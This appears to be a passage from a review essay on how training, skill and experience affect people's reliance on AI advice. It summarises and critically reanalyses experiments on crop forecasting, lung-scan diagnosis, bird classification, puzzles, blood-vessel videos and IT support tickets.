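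The finding that overestimators underuse AI advice is similarly hard to interpret. On the first six questions, overestimators switched to the AI's answer in 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for people who judged their scores correctly. Overconfidence might be the cause, but the AI was right two-thirds of the time, so anyone who ignored it for any reason would tend to score lower and be more likely to count as an overestimator.

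### Better predictions and less delegation

A much larger difference in skill comes from an experiment in which everyone learned a rule for one task but not for another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024), in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 611 people play the part of a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. The need depends on hours of sunshine $S$, temperature $T$ and wind speed $W$, plus a random error $\varepsilon$:

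$$\text{Meemmaseed} = 40 + 0.1\,S + 0.9\,W + \varepsilon$$

$$\text{Vussanut} = 40 + 0.15\,S + 0.55\,T - 0.3\,W + \varepsilon$$

Participants did not see these formulas. The researchers told them that Meemmaseed is unaffected by temperature but very sensitive to wind, which is most of what they needed to know, and gave no such help with Vussanut. Everyone studied 20 examples of each crop, including the AI's predictions and errors, and then made ten practice predictions with feedback. In each of ten paid rounds, they made a prediction for each crop and then chose whether to use the AI's instead, without seeing it.

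In two of the six versions of the experiment, the AI made the best possible predictions for both crops. In one of these, the random error was small but present in nearly every round. People were off by an average of 7.8 units for Meemmaseed and 12.0 for Vussanut, while the AI was off by about 2.5 for both. Almost everyone would have done best to hand over both predictions to the AI every time, but people handed over 78% of their Vussanut predictions and only 46% of their Meemmaseed ones. In the other version, where the random error was rare but large, they handed over 71% for Vussanut and 52% for Meemmaseed.

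We can roughly estimate how much this reluctance lowered their performance if we assume that people's own predictions were equally good in the rounds where they delegated and the rounds where they didn't.

| Average error after delegation | Small, frequent random error | Rare, large random error |
|---|---|---|
| Vussanut (no rule) | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Meemmaseed (rule), if people had delegated it as often as Vussanut | 3.7 | 4.4 |
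| Meemmaseed (rule), at the rate they actually delegated it | 5.4 | 5.7 |

On their own, people predicted Meemmaseed far better than Vussanut, but when the predictions they delegated are included, the advantage disappears in one version and nearly disappears in the other. Delegating probably reduced accuracy somewhat less than this suggests, because the people who kept making their own predictions may have been the better forecasters.

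People delegated less for Meemmaseed, which fits with how confident they were. About 40% of participants had at least a fair amount of confidence in their own Meemmaseed predictions, compared with 13% for Vussanut. They were right to feel more confident about Meemmaseed, but the AI's errors, which they had also seen in the examples and during practice, were much smaller than their own.

This is weak evidence about training compared with a randomized experiment, because all 611 people learned the Meemmaseed rule and none learned one for Vussanut. Meemmaseed is also easier, since nearly everything depends on one number, so people might have delegated it less even if nobody had told them about the wind. A stronger design would teach the Meemmaseed rule to a random half of the participants and compare how often each half delegated that crop. Erlei and colleagues also point out that a rule of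 thumb is a poor substitute for the knowledge of real experts, who may be more aware of their own strengths and weaknesses.

### How trained people react to AI errors

The second stage of the experiment by Gao and colleagues tested how people respond to learning how the AI's performance compared with their own. Each person saw three results for the AI, either all better than their own by 1 to 18 points or all worse by similar amounts, and made further predictions with the AI's advice under each result. According to *Training and AI Aversion*, trained people reduced their weight on the advice more than untrained people did when the AI had done worse than them, and relied on it more when it had done better.

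This sensitivity is useful only if the result helps predict how well the AI will do in future, and one bad prediction is very weak evidence of that. In the earlier example, the AI is typically off by 6 points and the person by 12. If both kinds of error follow a normal curve, she will be closer to the right answer than the AI about 30% of the time, although the AI is far better overall. If training cuts her typical error to 9 points, this rises to 37%. She will therefore see the AI do worse than her more often, and if trained people also react more strongly each time, they could end up giving it much less weight than it deserves.

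The reactions may be fairly small. In an early pilot study, Gao and colleagues found that a gap of 6 points in either direction had little effect, so they used only gaps of 0, 12 and 24 points in the main study. To calculate how many participants they needed, they assumed an average change in weight of about 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of about 25.

*Training and AI Aversion* also mentions follow-up studies in which the penalty for bad performance was clearer and extended to unrelated tasks. In one, Gao and colleagues planned to train people either to predict exam scores from application profiles or to predict body mass index from photographs, and then measure their use of advice on the other task. Because everyone in that design gets immediate feedback, it can show that trained people carry their reactions over to a new task, but not that they do so more than untrained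 people.

Erlei and colleagues found a similar carry-over. In some versions of their experiment, the AI made large systematic errors for Vussanut, but its predictions for Meemmaseed, the crop people knew about, were as good as possible. The Vussanut errors led people to delegate fewer Meemmaseed predictions too, 35% instead of 46% in one version and 41% instead of 52% in the other.

When the AI was bad at Meemmaseed and good at Vussanut, the carry-over did not cause this harm. Delegation of Vussanut predictions did not change significantly in one version and rose from 71% to 82% in the other. People in the second version rated the AI as less reliable and trustworthy overall than people whose AI was good at both crops did, but they still delegated more of the predictions it was good at.

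Task knowledge seems to have helped when the AI made errors on the crop that people knew about. People who predicted Meemmaseed better than the faulty AI delegated 10 to 20% of those predictions, while people who did worse than the AI delegated about 55%. For Vussanut, people delegated less to a faulty AI whether or not they could do better themselves. Erlei and colleagues conclude that people without a useful rule struggle to compare their own performance with the AI's. The Meemmaseed result is the best evidence in these experiments that knowing a task helps people decide when to reject an AI, although it was also easier to see who was doing better on that crop.

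People may need some experience of a task before they can judge an adviser at all. In a forecasting experiment by Tse, Hanaki and Mao, people who had no practice stage relied about as much on a poor algorithm as on a good one when they could freely adjust the algorithm's forecasts.

The students in the dot experiments did not react strongly to errors. Liang and colleagues looked at 73 students who asked for the algorithm's recommendation on at least one easy trial early in the test. These students could recognise its mistakes, because they got nearly all the easy trials right themselves. Even those who saw only mistakes at this stage often asked for its help later on hard trials. Liang and colleagues think this was because they had warned students that the algorithm would be wrong 30% of the time. That is plausible, but every student got the warning, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

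### Skill and knowledge of one's own accuracy

The clearest case is the extra practice on hard dot displays, which changed how often students asked for help without making them better at the task, so the effect must come from something other than skill. Knowing their scores can't be the whole explanation either, because students who practised only on easy displays asked for less help when they saw their scores during the test. The students with extra practice got feedback after each of 80 hard displays before they could use the algorithm. Failing repeatedly may have persuaded them more than reading a percentage would, or it may have mattered that they got this feedback before they had settled into a way of doing the test.

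I doubt that greater skill caused the small increase in acceptance in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because more skilled people need the AI's advice less.

Trained people's stronger reactions to the AI's results may come from a better understanding of what a result means, or just from a habit of changing course after each piece of feedback.

The logic tutorial had only four questions, so it probably taught little skill. It gave people some information about their own accuracy, but it also showed them an AI that was wrong half the time. The comparison between the two randomly assigned groups gives no firm evidence that the tutorial changed people's decisions.

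Skill made the most visible difference with the two crops, because people predicted much better for the crop whose rule they knew. They had practised both crops with feedback, so they had the same chance to learn their own accuracy on each. They seem to have misjudged how they compared with the AI. After going from poor to fairly good, they kept many predictions that the AI would have made with a third of the error. If knowing the rule was the reason, a course in the task would need to include the AI's accuracy on the same cases, so that people could see how much better the AI still was.

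None of these experiments fully separates the effect of learning the task from the effect of learning how accurate one is at it. To do that, researchers would have to teach the task to some people and not others, and within each group tell only some people how accurate they are. *Expertise, Personal Experience, and Algorithm Aversion (study 4)* (Gao, Wang and Wang, 2022) describes a plan for half of this design. The researchers would tell a random half of about 262 doctors how well they had done on a diagnosis task compared with an AI, without teaching them anything about the diagnoses. They would then count how often each doctor switched to the AI's diagnosis when the two differed. Any difference between the groups would come from what the doctors had learned about their own accuracy and the AI's, because their medical skill would not have changed.

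## Experiments in which people learn the task with AI help

A hospital that teaches trainees to read scans could include its AI software's marks on the practice scans, so that trainees learn from the software's readings as well as the instructor's. They might learn more than they would in a course without AI. They might also come to depend on the marks and do worse when the software is off, or pick up its mistakes.

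### Lung cancer diagnosis with and without the software

*Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two field experiments at a large teaching hospital in China with master's students in medical sciences who had no experience of reading scans. In the first experiment, 336 students attended a one-hour lecture and then a 25-minute workshop in which an instructor went through ten real cases. Each student then diagnosed 30 chest scans, 15 of which showed cancer.

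The software outlined the suspicious nodule (a small lump in the lung), listed seven of its features, such as size and volume, and gave a probability of cancer. With a probability of 50% or more counted as a diagnosis of cancer, the software was right on 25 of the 30 scans (83%). The researchers randomly assigned students to attend a workshop with or without the software's output and then to diagnose the 30 scans with or without it, which made four groups of 84.

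In the table, "training" is the workshop and "practice" is the 30 scans. Precision is the share of a student's cancer diagnoses that were right, and recall is the share of the cancers that the student found. The last two columns are calculated from the average accuracy and recall.

| Software used in | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cancers found (of 15) | False alarms (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
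| Neither | 68% | 65% | 79% | 11.8 | 6.5 |
| Training only | 71% | 70% | 75% | 11.2 | 4.9 |
| Practice only | 75% | 80% | 71% | 10.6 | 2.9 |
| Both | 81% | 81% | 83% | 12.5 | 3.1 |

Training with the software raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points for students who then worked alone and by about 6 points for those who then worked with the software. The difference between the gains could be due to chance. Even the best group was slightly less accurate than the software alone, so no group reached complementary performance.

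Recall fell when students had the software in only one phase because they became less ready to diagnose cancer. Students who never had the software called 61% of the scans cancer, although only half were, so they caught many tumours but also flagged many harmless nodules. Students who had it only in training called 54% of scans cancer, and those who had it only in practice called 45%. Both groups were also better at telling cancers from harmless nodules, but not by enough to make up for the tumours they missed through caution. Their $d'$, the signal detection measure of this ability, was about 1.1 and 1.4 respectively, compared with about 1.0 for students who never had the software. Students who had it in both phases reached about 1.8, and could avoid most of the false alarms and still find more cancers.

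The fall is statistically clear only for the students who had the software in practice alone. The 4-point fall with training only and the 4-point rise with both could be due to chance.

The software's probabilities may explain why the practice-only group was so cautious. Raising the cutoff for a cancer verdict from 50% to 95% increases the software's errors from 5 scans to 13. This changes the verdict only on scans with probabilities between the two cutoffs, so at least eight of the 15 cancers must have been in that range. Students who have never seen the software may take 70% as a reason to wait, while those who saw such figures next to the instructor's diagnosis in the workshop may have learned that they usually mean cancer.

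### What happened to reliance

Among students who had the software in practice, those who had also trained with it rejected its correct advice 16% of the time, compared with 23% for those who had not. They rejected its wrong advice 65% of the time, compared with 67%. The whole 6-point gain in accuracy therefore came from accepting more correct advice. They were no better at catching the software's errors, but it was wrong on only five scans, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change in either direction.

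He and colleagues conclude that training with AI helps novices evaluate its recommendations critically, but with the 50% cutoff, the result is better described as less underreliance.

With the 95% cutoff, the pattern reverses. Students who had trained with the software rejected wrong advice 81% of the time, compared with 71% for the others, while the two groups rejected right advice about equally often (19% and 21%). But the students' diagnoses are the same in both analyses. Suppose the software gives a cancerous tumour an 80% chance of being cancer and the student diagnoses cancer. This counts as accepting right advice under the first cutoff and as rejecting wrong advice under the second. The software displayed a probability and left the diagnosis to the student, so neither cutoff describes exactly what she accepted or rejected. Both analyses are consistent with the students having learned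 to take middling probabilities more seriously.

Only the students who practised without the software show the workshop's effect on scan reading alone, which was a gain of 3 points. Some of the larger gain among students who practised with the software may have come from learning to read its display, which is knowledge of the tool as much as of the task. RAIR and RSR can't show whether it did, because the design was concurrent.

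### After the software is switched off

The second experiment tested how well students could diagnose scans without the software. Three groups of 80 new students all diagnosed the last 15 scans unaided. One group never had the software. Another had it for the first 15 scans but not in the workshop. The third had it only in the workshop, in a reduced version that showed the outlined nodule and the probability but none of the seven features.

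On the last 15 scans, the group that had never had the software was right 78% of the time, compared with 88% for the group that had just lost access to it. The second group also had better precision and recall, and its confidence matched its accuracy slightly better. The reduced version in the workshop led to 82% accuracy. Its effects on precision and recall were less certain, and it did not improve the match between confidence and accuracy.

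So students learned something from working with the software for 15 scans that lasted for at least the next 15. While they had the software, they rejected 76% of its wrong verdicts and 14% of its right ones, so they had not simply copied it.

He and colleagues had wondered whether the first experiment worked only because the list of features gave students a ready-made method. The result with the reduced version suggests otherwise, since students could learn from scans paired with probabilities. They describe the effect of the reduced version as smaller than that of the full version in the first experiment, but accuracy rose by 4.7 points with the reduced version and 3.2 with the full one. These figures come from different groups and different sets of scans, so they don't show which version teaches better. The second experiment also can't show that AI help works better during practice than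 during training, because the practice group saw more cases with the software and got more information on each.

The main limitation of both experiments is that every student attended the lecture and a workshop. The results therefore show what AI adds to a course in scan reading, but not how the course itself affected students' use of advice. Testing that would require a group that got the software without the course. The researchers also did not list trust among their outcomes.

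### Shared errors

If trainees all learn from the same software, they may make the same mistakes. A second opinion is then worth less, because the second reader will often miss what the first one missed. To test this, He and colleagues put students from the same group into simulated panels of three and took the majority diagnosis.

If three readers each have an error rate of $q$ and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right with probability

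$$1 - (3q^2 - 2q^3)$$

In the second experiment, students who never had the software had an error rate of 22%. If their mistakes were independent, panels of these students would be right about 87% of the time. They were actually right 82% of the time. The gap of about 5 points is the "dependence penalty", the accuracy that a panel loses because its members make the same mistakes.

| Software used in | One student | Panel of three | Panel if errors were unrelated | Penalty (points) |
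|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First experiment* | | | | |
| Neither | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% | 5.1 |
| Training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% | 6.4 |
| Practice only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% | 2.3 |
| Both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% | 2.0 |
| *Second experiment, last 15 scans* | | | | |
| Neither | 77.8% | 82.1% | 87.4% | 5.2 |
| First half of practice | 87.7% | 93.2% | 95.8% | 2.6 |
| Training only, reduced version | 82.4% | 86.1% | 91.9% | 5.8 |

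Students who had the software only in training had the highest penalty in both experiments, but the increase was small, and their panels still did better than panels of students who never had the software. Using the software in practice made a larger difference, roughly halving the penalty, even though everyone was looking at the same output. One likely reason is that novices tend to make mistakes on the same difficult scans, and the software helped them with some of those. The formula treats all scans as equally hard, so a penalty appears even in groups that never saw the software.

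A second measure counts how many other students in the group made the same errors as a given student. In the second experiment, it averaged 31.9 for students who never had the software and 18.4 for those who had it in the first half of practice. Part of this difference arises because a group that makes fewer errors has fewer to share. Both measures compare students only with one another, so they do not show whether students pick up the software's particular mistakes.

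### Does learning on the job improve reliance?

Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked whether people who learn more while working with an AI also rely on it more appropriately. In their experiment, from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 100 online participants classified pictures of four species of black bird. After seeing one example of each species, they took a test of eight pictures, classified 16 more with AI advice, and then took another eight-picture test without it. For each of the 16, they answered, saw the advice and could then change their answer, but nobody told them whether they were right. The researchers chose these pictures so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

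Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw example pictures of the species the AI named and the species it ranked second. The examples had verified labels, so people could learn to identify the birds from them even when the AI's answer was wrong.

On average, people who saw examples got 0.63 more pictures right out of eight on the second test than on the first, while the others got 0.19 fewer right. The difference between the groups was statistically significant. Both measures of reliance were also higher with examples (RSR was 75% instead of 65%, and RAIR was 66% instead of 58%), but either difference could be due to chance.

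Schemmer and colleagues then looked at whether the people who learned more relied on the AI better. The plain correlation between learning and RSR was weak, at 0.18, and there was almost none with RAIR. A statistical model that also included the first test score found a significant link between learning and RSR. In that model, learning has a coefficient of 0.05 and the first score one of 0.08. Since learning is the second score $K_2$ minus the first score $K_1$, the two terms can be rewritten:

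$$0.05\,(K_2 - K_1) + 0.08\,K_1 = 0.05\,K_2 + 0.03\,K_1$$

People who did well on either test were better at keeping their right answers. With only eight pictures in each test, the second score may partly reflect how good people were at the start. The researchers randomly assigned the examples but not how much people learned, so keeping right answers could also have helped people learn. For example, someone who resists wrong advice about a crow may remember crows better in the final test.

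Among people who saw examples, those who learned more had a higher RAIR. Among people who saw only verdicts, those who learned more had a higher RSR but tended to have a lower RAIR, and they followed the AI less overall, as one would expect if they were more self-confident. The researchers suggest that people who learned nothing from the verdicts deferred to the AI, which raised their RAIR. These comparisons are exploratory and each involve fewer than 50 people.

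### When heavy use goes with weaker skills

*The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who used AI a lot ended up with weaker skills. The 132 participants solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. They worked alone for eight minutes, then in one of three randomly assigned groups for 20 minutes, then alone again for eight minutes. In the middle phase, one group had no AI, one could ask an AI to reveal the position of one object per puzzle, and one could ask for three. Each request lowered their score by a fifth of a point if they solved the puzzle. The AI was always right, so the experiment could measure skill but not the ability to reject bad advice.

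The researchers matched the 24 people who asked for help on more than 40% of the puzzles with people who never asked and had done about equally well at the start. In the final phase, these heavy users took 116 seconds per puzzle and put 4.15 objects in the right place, compared with 78 seconds and 4.99 objects for their matches. Light users were about as fast as their own matches and placed slightly more objects correctly (4.95 versus 4.61), though that difference could be due to chance.

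People chose how often to ask for help, so these comparisons can't show that heavy use caused the weaker performance. If two people do equally well in the first eight minutes, the one who finds it harder to improve will probably ask for more help later. The matching was also rough. In the three-position group, people who started out weaker asked for help more often, so the heavy users' matches should have done worse than the light users' matches. Instead, they finished well ahead.

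The randomly assigned conditions provide better evidence, and they show less harm. On average, people who could ask for three positions did no worse in the final phase than people who had no AI. Those who could ask for only one placed somewhat fewer objects correctly per minute, but the evidence for this difference was weak ($p = 0.08$). Wu and colleagues suggest that a single position interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier, and sometimes it repeated information already given in the puzzle.

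The average for the three-position group may hide a difference between stronger and weaker starters. People who had started in the better half placed 5.19 objects per minute at the end, and those in the weaker half placed 2.63. Without AI, the two halves placed 4.82 and 3.36. People in the weaker half also asked for help more often and thought for less time before asking, yet they were more likely to believe they had found a strategy. If this holds up in larger samples, weaker performers, who most need to learn the task, may learn the least from practising it with AI.

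### Why AI help taught some people and not others

Experiments that randomly assigned access to AI also found harm. Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 high-school students unrestricted use of GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better while practising than students without the chatbot, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) reports that a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss.

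The lung cancer and puzzle experiments don't fit the idea that AI should give learners hints and hold back the answers. The lung cancer software gave its full assessment of every scan, and students learned from it. The puzzle AI revealed at most half of the answer, and people learned no more than they did without it.

He and colleagues think that the learner has to keep working on the problem. A student with the software still has to diagnose the scan in front of her, and the lung cancer researchers gave students a reason to examine the scans closely by rewarding the most accurate ones with money. A student with a chatbot can copy a solution without reading the question. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with 354 people on fraction problems, participants could get a full solution from GPT-5 by typing "answer?". People who had this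 help for 12 problems did worse on the next three, which they had to solve alone.

But the puzzle AI left people plenty of work, so copying can't be the whole explanation. Another difference is whether the output helps with later cases. An outlined nodule with a 90% probability of cancer shows a student what a cancer can look like, and she can look for the same shape on other scans. The position of one object in a puzzle is mostly useful for that puzzle, and providing it spares people some of the reasoning they were supposed to be learning.

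The effect of AI help also depends on what people could have learned from without it. In the puzzle experiment everyone saw the correct solution after each puzzle, and in the fractions experiment everyone saw it after a wrong answer, so the AI could add little information but could take away practice. The published procedure for the lung cancer experiments mentions no such feedback on the 30 scans, so a verdict that was right five times out of six was probably the best guide students had. The bird experiment is consistent with this. Without feedback, people learned nothing from verdicts that were wrong half the time, but they did learn from pictures with verified labels.

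If this is right, training with AI should work better when the AI is accurate and learners see many cases. Two studies of medical students reading X-rays are consistent with this. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education*, a review, reports that training with AI improved students' detection of hip fractures in one study but made no significant difference for chest X-rays in the other. Students in the hip study practised on 100 cases and those in the chest study on 15. The chest software was also less accurate, because it had to detect several conditions at once. The studies differed in too many ways to show which difference affected the results.

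The most useful experiment would compare people who get the correct answer after each scan with people who get only the software's answer. If the software's answer mainly substitutes for feedback, the software should add little in a course where an instructor already gives the correct diagnosis. The first lung cancer experiment is some evidence that the software's answers are not only a substitute for feedback, because students learned slightly more with the software even though the workshop without it covered similar information about each case.

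## Studies that sort users by skill or experience

A short course makes most people only a little better at a task, so training experiments usually compare people of similar skill. Skill varies much more among people who have done the same work for months or years. Some researchers have therefore sorted people by their existing skill or experience and measured how much an AI tool helps each group.

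### Spotting clogged blood vessels

Stall Catchers is an online game in which volunteers help with Alzheimer's research. They watch short videos of blood moving through mouse brains and decide whether a marked vessel is flowing or stalled (clogged). For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 players aged 18 to 82, from novices to experts.

Each player judged 140 videos in four stages, and half of the videos in each stage showed a stall. Players first judged 20 videos on their own and saw the right answer after each. They then judged 40 alone without feedback, which measured their unaided accuracy. For the next 40, an AI's recommendation was on the screen from the start, and players saw the right answer after deciding. For the last 40, they saw recommendations but got no feedback, which measured their assisted accuracy.

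The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its errors. They randomly assigned each player one of three versions, all of which were right on 30 of the 40 videos.

| Version of the AI | Stalled videos right (of 20) | Flowing videos right (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 15 | 15 |
| Under-reports stalls | 11 | 19 |
| Over-reports stalls | 19 | 11 |

Average accuracy rose from 66% without the AI to 73% with it. Inkpen and colleagues then clustered the players into three groups by their unaided accuracy on the 40 videos without feedback.

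| Group | Players | Alone, with feedback | Alone, no feedback | With AI and feedback | With AI, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 53% | 51% | 70% | 67% |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| High performers | 9 | 83% | 88% | 89% | 88% |

Low performers gained the most. Fifteen of the 16 improved and none got worse, but as a group they stayed clearly below the AI's 75%. Middle performers roughly matched the AI, and high performers did as well with it as without it.

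### Did the high performers judge the advice better?

High performers agreed with more of the AI's right recommendations than the other groups did, and with fewer of its wrong ones. Inkpen and colleagues conclude that high performers could generally tell when to follow the AI. But a high performer who never looked at the recommendations would show the same pattern, because she would usually be right. If she were right on 88% of videos, she would agree with 88% of the right recommendations and 12% of the wrong ones by coincidence.

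The next table shows how often each group agreed with the AI and how often we would expect them to agree if they had ignored it. For the expected rate, we assume that players working alone would be equally accurate on the videos the AI got right and the ones it got wrong.

| Group | Agreed with right advice | Expected if they ignored it | Agreed with wrong advice | Expected if they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
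| Low performers | 77% | 51% | 64% | 49% |
| Middle performers | 77% | 68% | 40% | 32% |
| High performers | 91% | 88% | 20% | 12% |

High performers look much like people who ignored the AI. They agreed with slightly more of its right advice and somewhat more of its wrong advice than people ignoring it would have. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so the two effects cancelled out. With only nine people, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

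The low performers changed their behaviour most. The advice moved them 26 points towards right recommendations and 15 points towards wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart, but they also followed a lot of bad advice. Their performance still improved considerably because the AI was much better at the task than they were.

Players saw each recommendation before they answered, so RAIR and RSR can't be calculated, and we can't tell from this experiment whether high performers are better judges of advice. Inkpen and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

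### Why the middle group had mixed results

Of the 33 middle performers, 20 improved with the AI, 11 got worse and two stayed the same. Much of this variation follows from how close their accuracy was to the AI's. If a player's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the AI will be right in about 74% of its disagreements with a low performer, 59% of those with a middle performer and 29% of those with a high performer. A low performer can therefore gain by accepting the AI's answer in almost every disagreement, and a high performer can do well by keeping their own. A middle performer who does either will be about as accurate as before, and has to judge when to accept the AI's answer to do much better.

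Luck also contributed to the mixed results. A score on 40 videos varies by about 7 points by chance, so the difference between two such scores varies by about 10. If the AI had raised every middle performer's true accuracy by 6 points, about eight of the 33 would still have scored lower the second time. Eleven did, which is only weak evidence that the AI harmed some of these players.

The AI's balance of errors seemed to matter most in this group.

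| Version of the AI | Middle performers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Players who beat the AI's 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 12 | 66% | 70% | 2 |
| Under-reports stalls | 13 | 68% | 72% | 5 |
| Over-reports stalls | 8 | 70% | 80% | 6 |

Working alone, the 58 players recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. The AI that over-reported stalls caught nearly all the stalls that people tended to miss. Its errors were almost all on flowing vessels, where people could usually see that it was wrong. Middle performers who used it averaged 80% accuracy, compared with 70% for the players alone and 75% for the AI alone, so they achieved complementary performance on average.

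Players of all skill levels rejected 68% of the over-reporting AI's wrong recommendations and 48% of the under-reporting AI's. This difference mostly reflects which videos the errors fell on, not better judgement of advice. Judging by their unaided scores, players who ignored the AI would have rejected about 75% and 58%. Players also didn't need to understand the AI's weakness to benefit, since most players in every condition thought it made equal numbers of errors on stalled and flowing vessels.

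This suggests that the best course content depends on the AI. Lessons in recognising stalls would help less with an AI that already detects 95% of them than with one that misses nearly half. Lessons in recognising flowing vessels would help people reject more of the over-reporting AI's false alarms.

The evidence for the effect of the AI's balance is weak, though. Only eight middle performers used the over-reporting version, and across all 58 players the three versions made no significant difference. The significant result within the middle group ($p = 0.043$) is for accuracy averaged across performance with and without the AI, and the players with the over-reporting version were slightly ahead before they saw any advice.

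Players who rated the AI above themselves were more likely to have improved with it. Of the 30 survey respondents who did better with the AI, 16 rated it above themselves, compared with one of the 11 who did worse. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that a favourable view of the AI may have made players more willing to take its advice. But players gave these ratings after using the AI, and weaker players had more reason to rate it above themselves and more to gain from it.

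### Luck in the first score

Across all 58 players, those with lower unaided accuracy gained more from the AI (correlation −0.59). Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI helped everyone equally, because unusually low or high scores are partly luck and tend not to last. This effect, regression to the mean, may also explain much of the underestimators' fall after the logic tutorial.

Let $s$ be a player's true skill, $g$ the AI's benefit, which is the same for everyone, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the luck in her two scores. Her unaided score is $s + e_1$ and her assisted score is $s + g + e_2$, so her measured gain is

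$$(s + g + e_2) - (s + e_1) = g + e_2 - e_1$$

Bad luck in the unaided test lowers her starting score and raises her gain by the same amount. The two will therefore be negatively correlated:

$$r = -\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sigma_{\text{score}}\;\sigma_{\text{gain}}}$$

Here $\sigma_e$ is the typical amount of luck in a 40-video score, about 7 points. Unaided scores varied by about 13 points between players, and luck alone would make gains vary by about 10 points. These figures give a correlation of about −0.4, so luck could account for much of the −0.59.

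Scores on the first 20 videos, which came with feedback, offer a rough check on the role of luck in the sorting test, because the researchers didn't use them to sort players. Low performers scored 53% on those videos, so their 51% on the sorting test was not especially unlucky. Measured from the earlier score, their gain falls only from 16 points to 14. High performers scored 83%, so some of their 88% on the sorting test was probably luck, and their gain rises from zero to 5 points. The large gain among low performers therefore looks real, but the finding that the AI didn't help high performers is much less certain. It is based on nine people, and 5 points is one more right answer in 20.

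Even if luck played no part, weaker players should gain more from a 75% accurate AI because they make more mistakes that it can correct. The correlation is therefore weak evidence of whether weaker or stronger players use advice better.

The experiment also had no group that judged all 140 videos without the AI, so some of the gain could come from practice. Players had seen the right answers to 60 videos before the final test. But Inkpen and colleagues found no significant change between the two stages without the AI or between the two with it, which suggests that practice had little effect.

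### Years of experience in IT support

Allen and Choudhury, in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, predicted that people with a moderate amount of experience would benefit most from an algorithm. They expected this because they thought experience would make people better at recognising bad advice, but by less with each additional year, and would also make them more averse to advice from algorithms.

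The study took place at a large Indian technology company, where 153 IT support workers handled "help tickets", requests to fix problems such as a lost password or a failed server. The company had about 7,000 sets of instructions for solving these problems, and workers could spend half an hour finding the right one. A new tool suggested likely sets for each ticket and carried one out after the worker had chosen it and checked the details. The tool's top suggestion was right about 90% of the time, but nobody told the workers this.

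Each worker had an hour of training on the tool, then four hours to resolve eight tickets. They usually did four by hand and nearly identical versions of those four with the tool. The researchers randomised which set came first. Overall, workers resolved 70% of the tickets they did with the tool and 68% of those they did by hand, and the difference was not significant.

Results differed greatly between workers, which the averages don't show. The table shows how many percentage points the tool added to the share of tickets resolved. The last column excludes tickets a worker had already seen in the other format.

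| Years of IT experience | All tickets | Tickets seen for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | −21 | −29 |
| Over 3, up to 6 | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | −5 | +5 |

The predicted rise and fall with experience appeared. The evidence for the rise is stronger, because in both columns the least experienced workers did much worse with the tool and those with seven to nine years of experience did much better. The fall is clear across all tickets, but for first-time tickets the difference between the two most experienced groups could be due to chance.

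More senior employees also got different tickets. To account for this, Allen and Choudhury compared each worker's results with and without the tool. They found the same rise and fall among mid-level employees, who all drew from the same pool of tickets.

The least experienced workers did worse with the tool than without it, which surprised the researchers. In interviews, these workers said they often couldn't tell whether a suggestion was right and didn't want to risk carrying out a wrong one. They also gave up on harder tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced workers gave up on easy and hard tickets alike. They said they would be responsible if a suggestion took down an important server, and one explained, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

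Overall, workers rejected 16% of the tool's correct top suggestions and accepted 63% of its wrong ones. Rejecting correct suggestions did more harm because correct suggestions were so common. By the break-even rule, extra wariness toward a 90% accurate tool helps only if acceptance of wrong suggestions falls by more than nine times as many percentage points as acceptance of correct ones.

However, the experiment may overstate the harm of caution, because a ticket counted as unresolved if the worker decided not to use any of the suggestions. In ordinary work, someone would then resolve it by hand. An engineer with 12 years of experience would lose some time doing this but may well fix the problem.

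Years of experience are also an imperfect measure of skill. Success with manual tickets rose with experience, but not by enough to rule out chance. Senior employees got tickets meant for their level, so they may have been more skilled than these results suggest. Either way, the fall among the most experienced workers can't show what happens when someone simply gets better at the task.

### When people are better or worse than the AI

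AI advice might help or hurt a player who is right 88% of the time, depending on whether the AI is 95% or 75% accurate. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how people's skill relative to the AI's matters, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, each with results for people alone, the AI alone and both together.

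To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better ($g = -0.23$).

The results depended strongly on who was better to begin with:

- Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$).
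- Where the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$), although it beat people alone by a wide margin ($g = 0.74$).

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate on different tasks.

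| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

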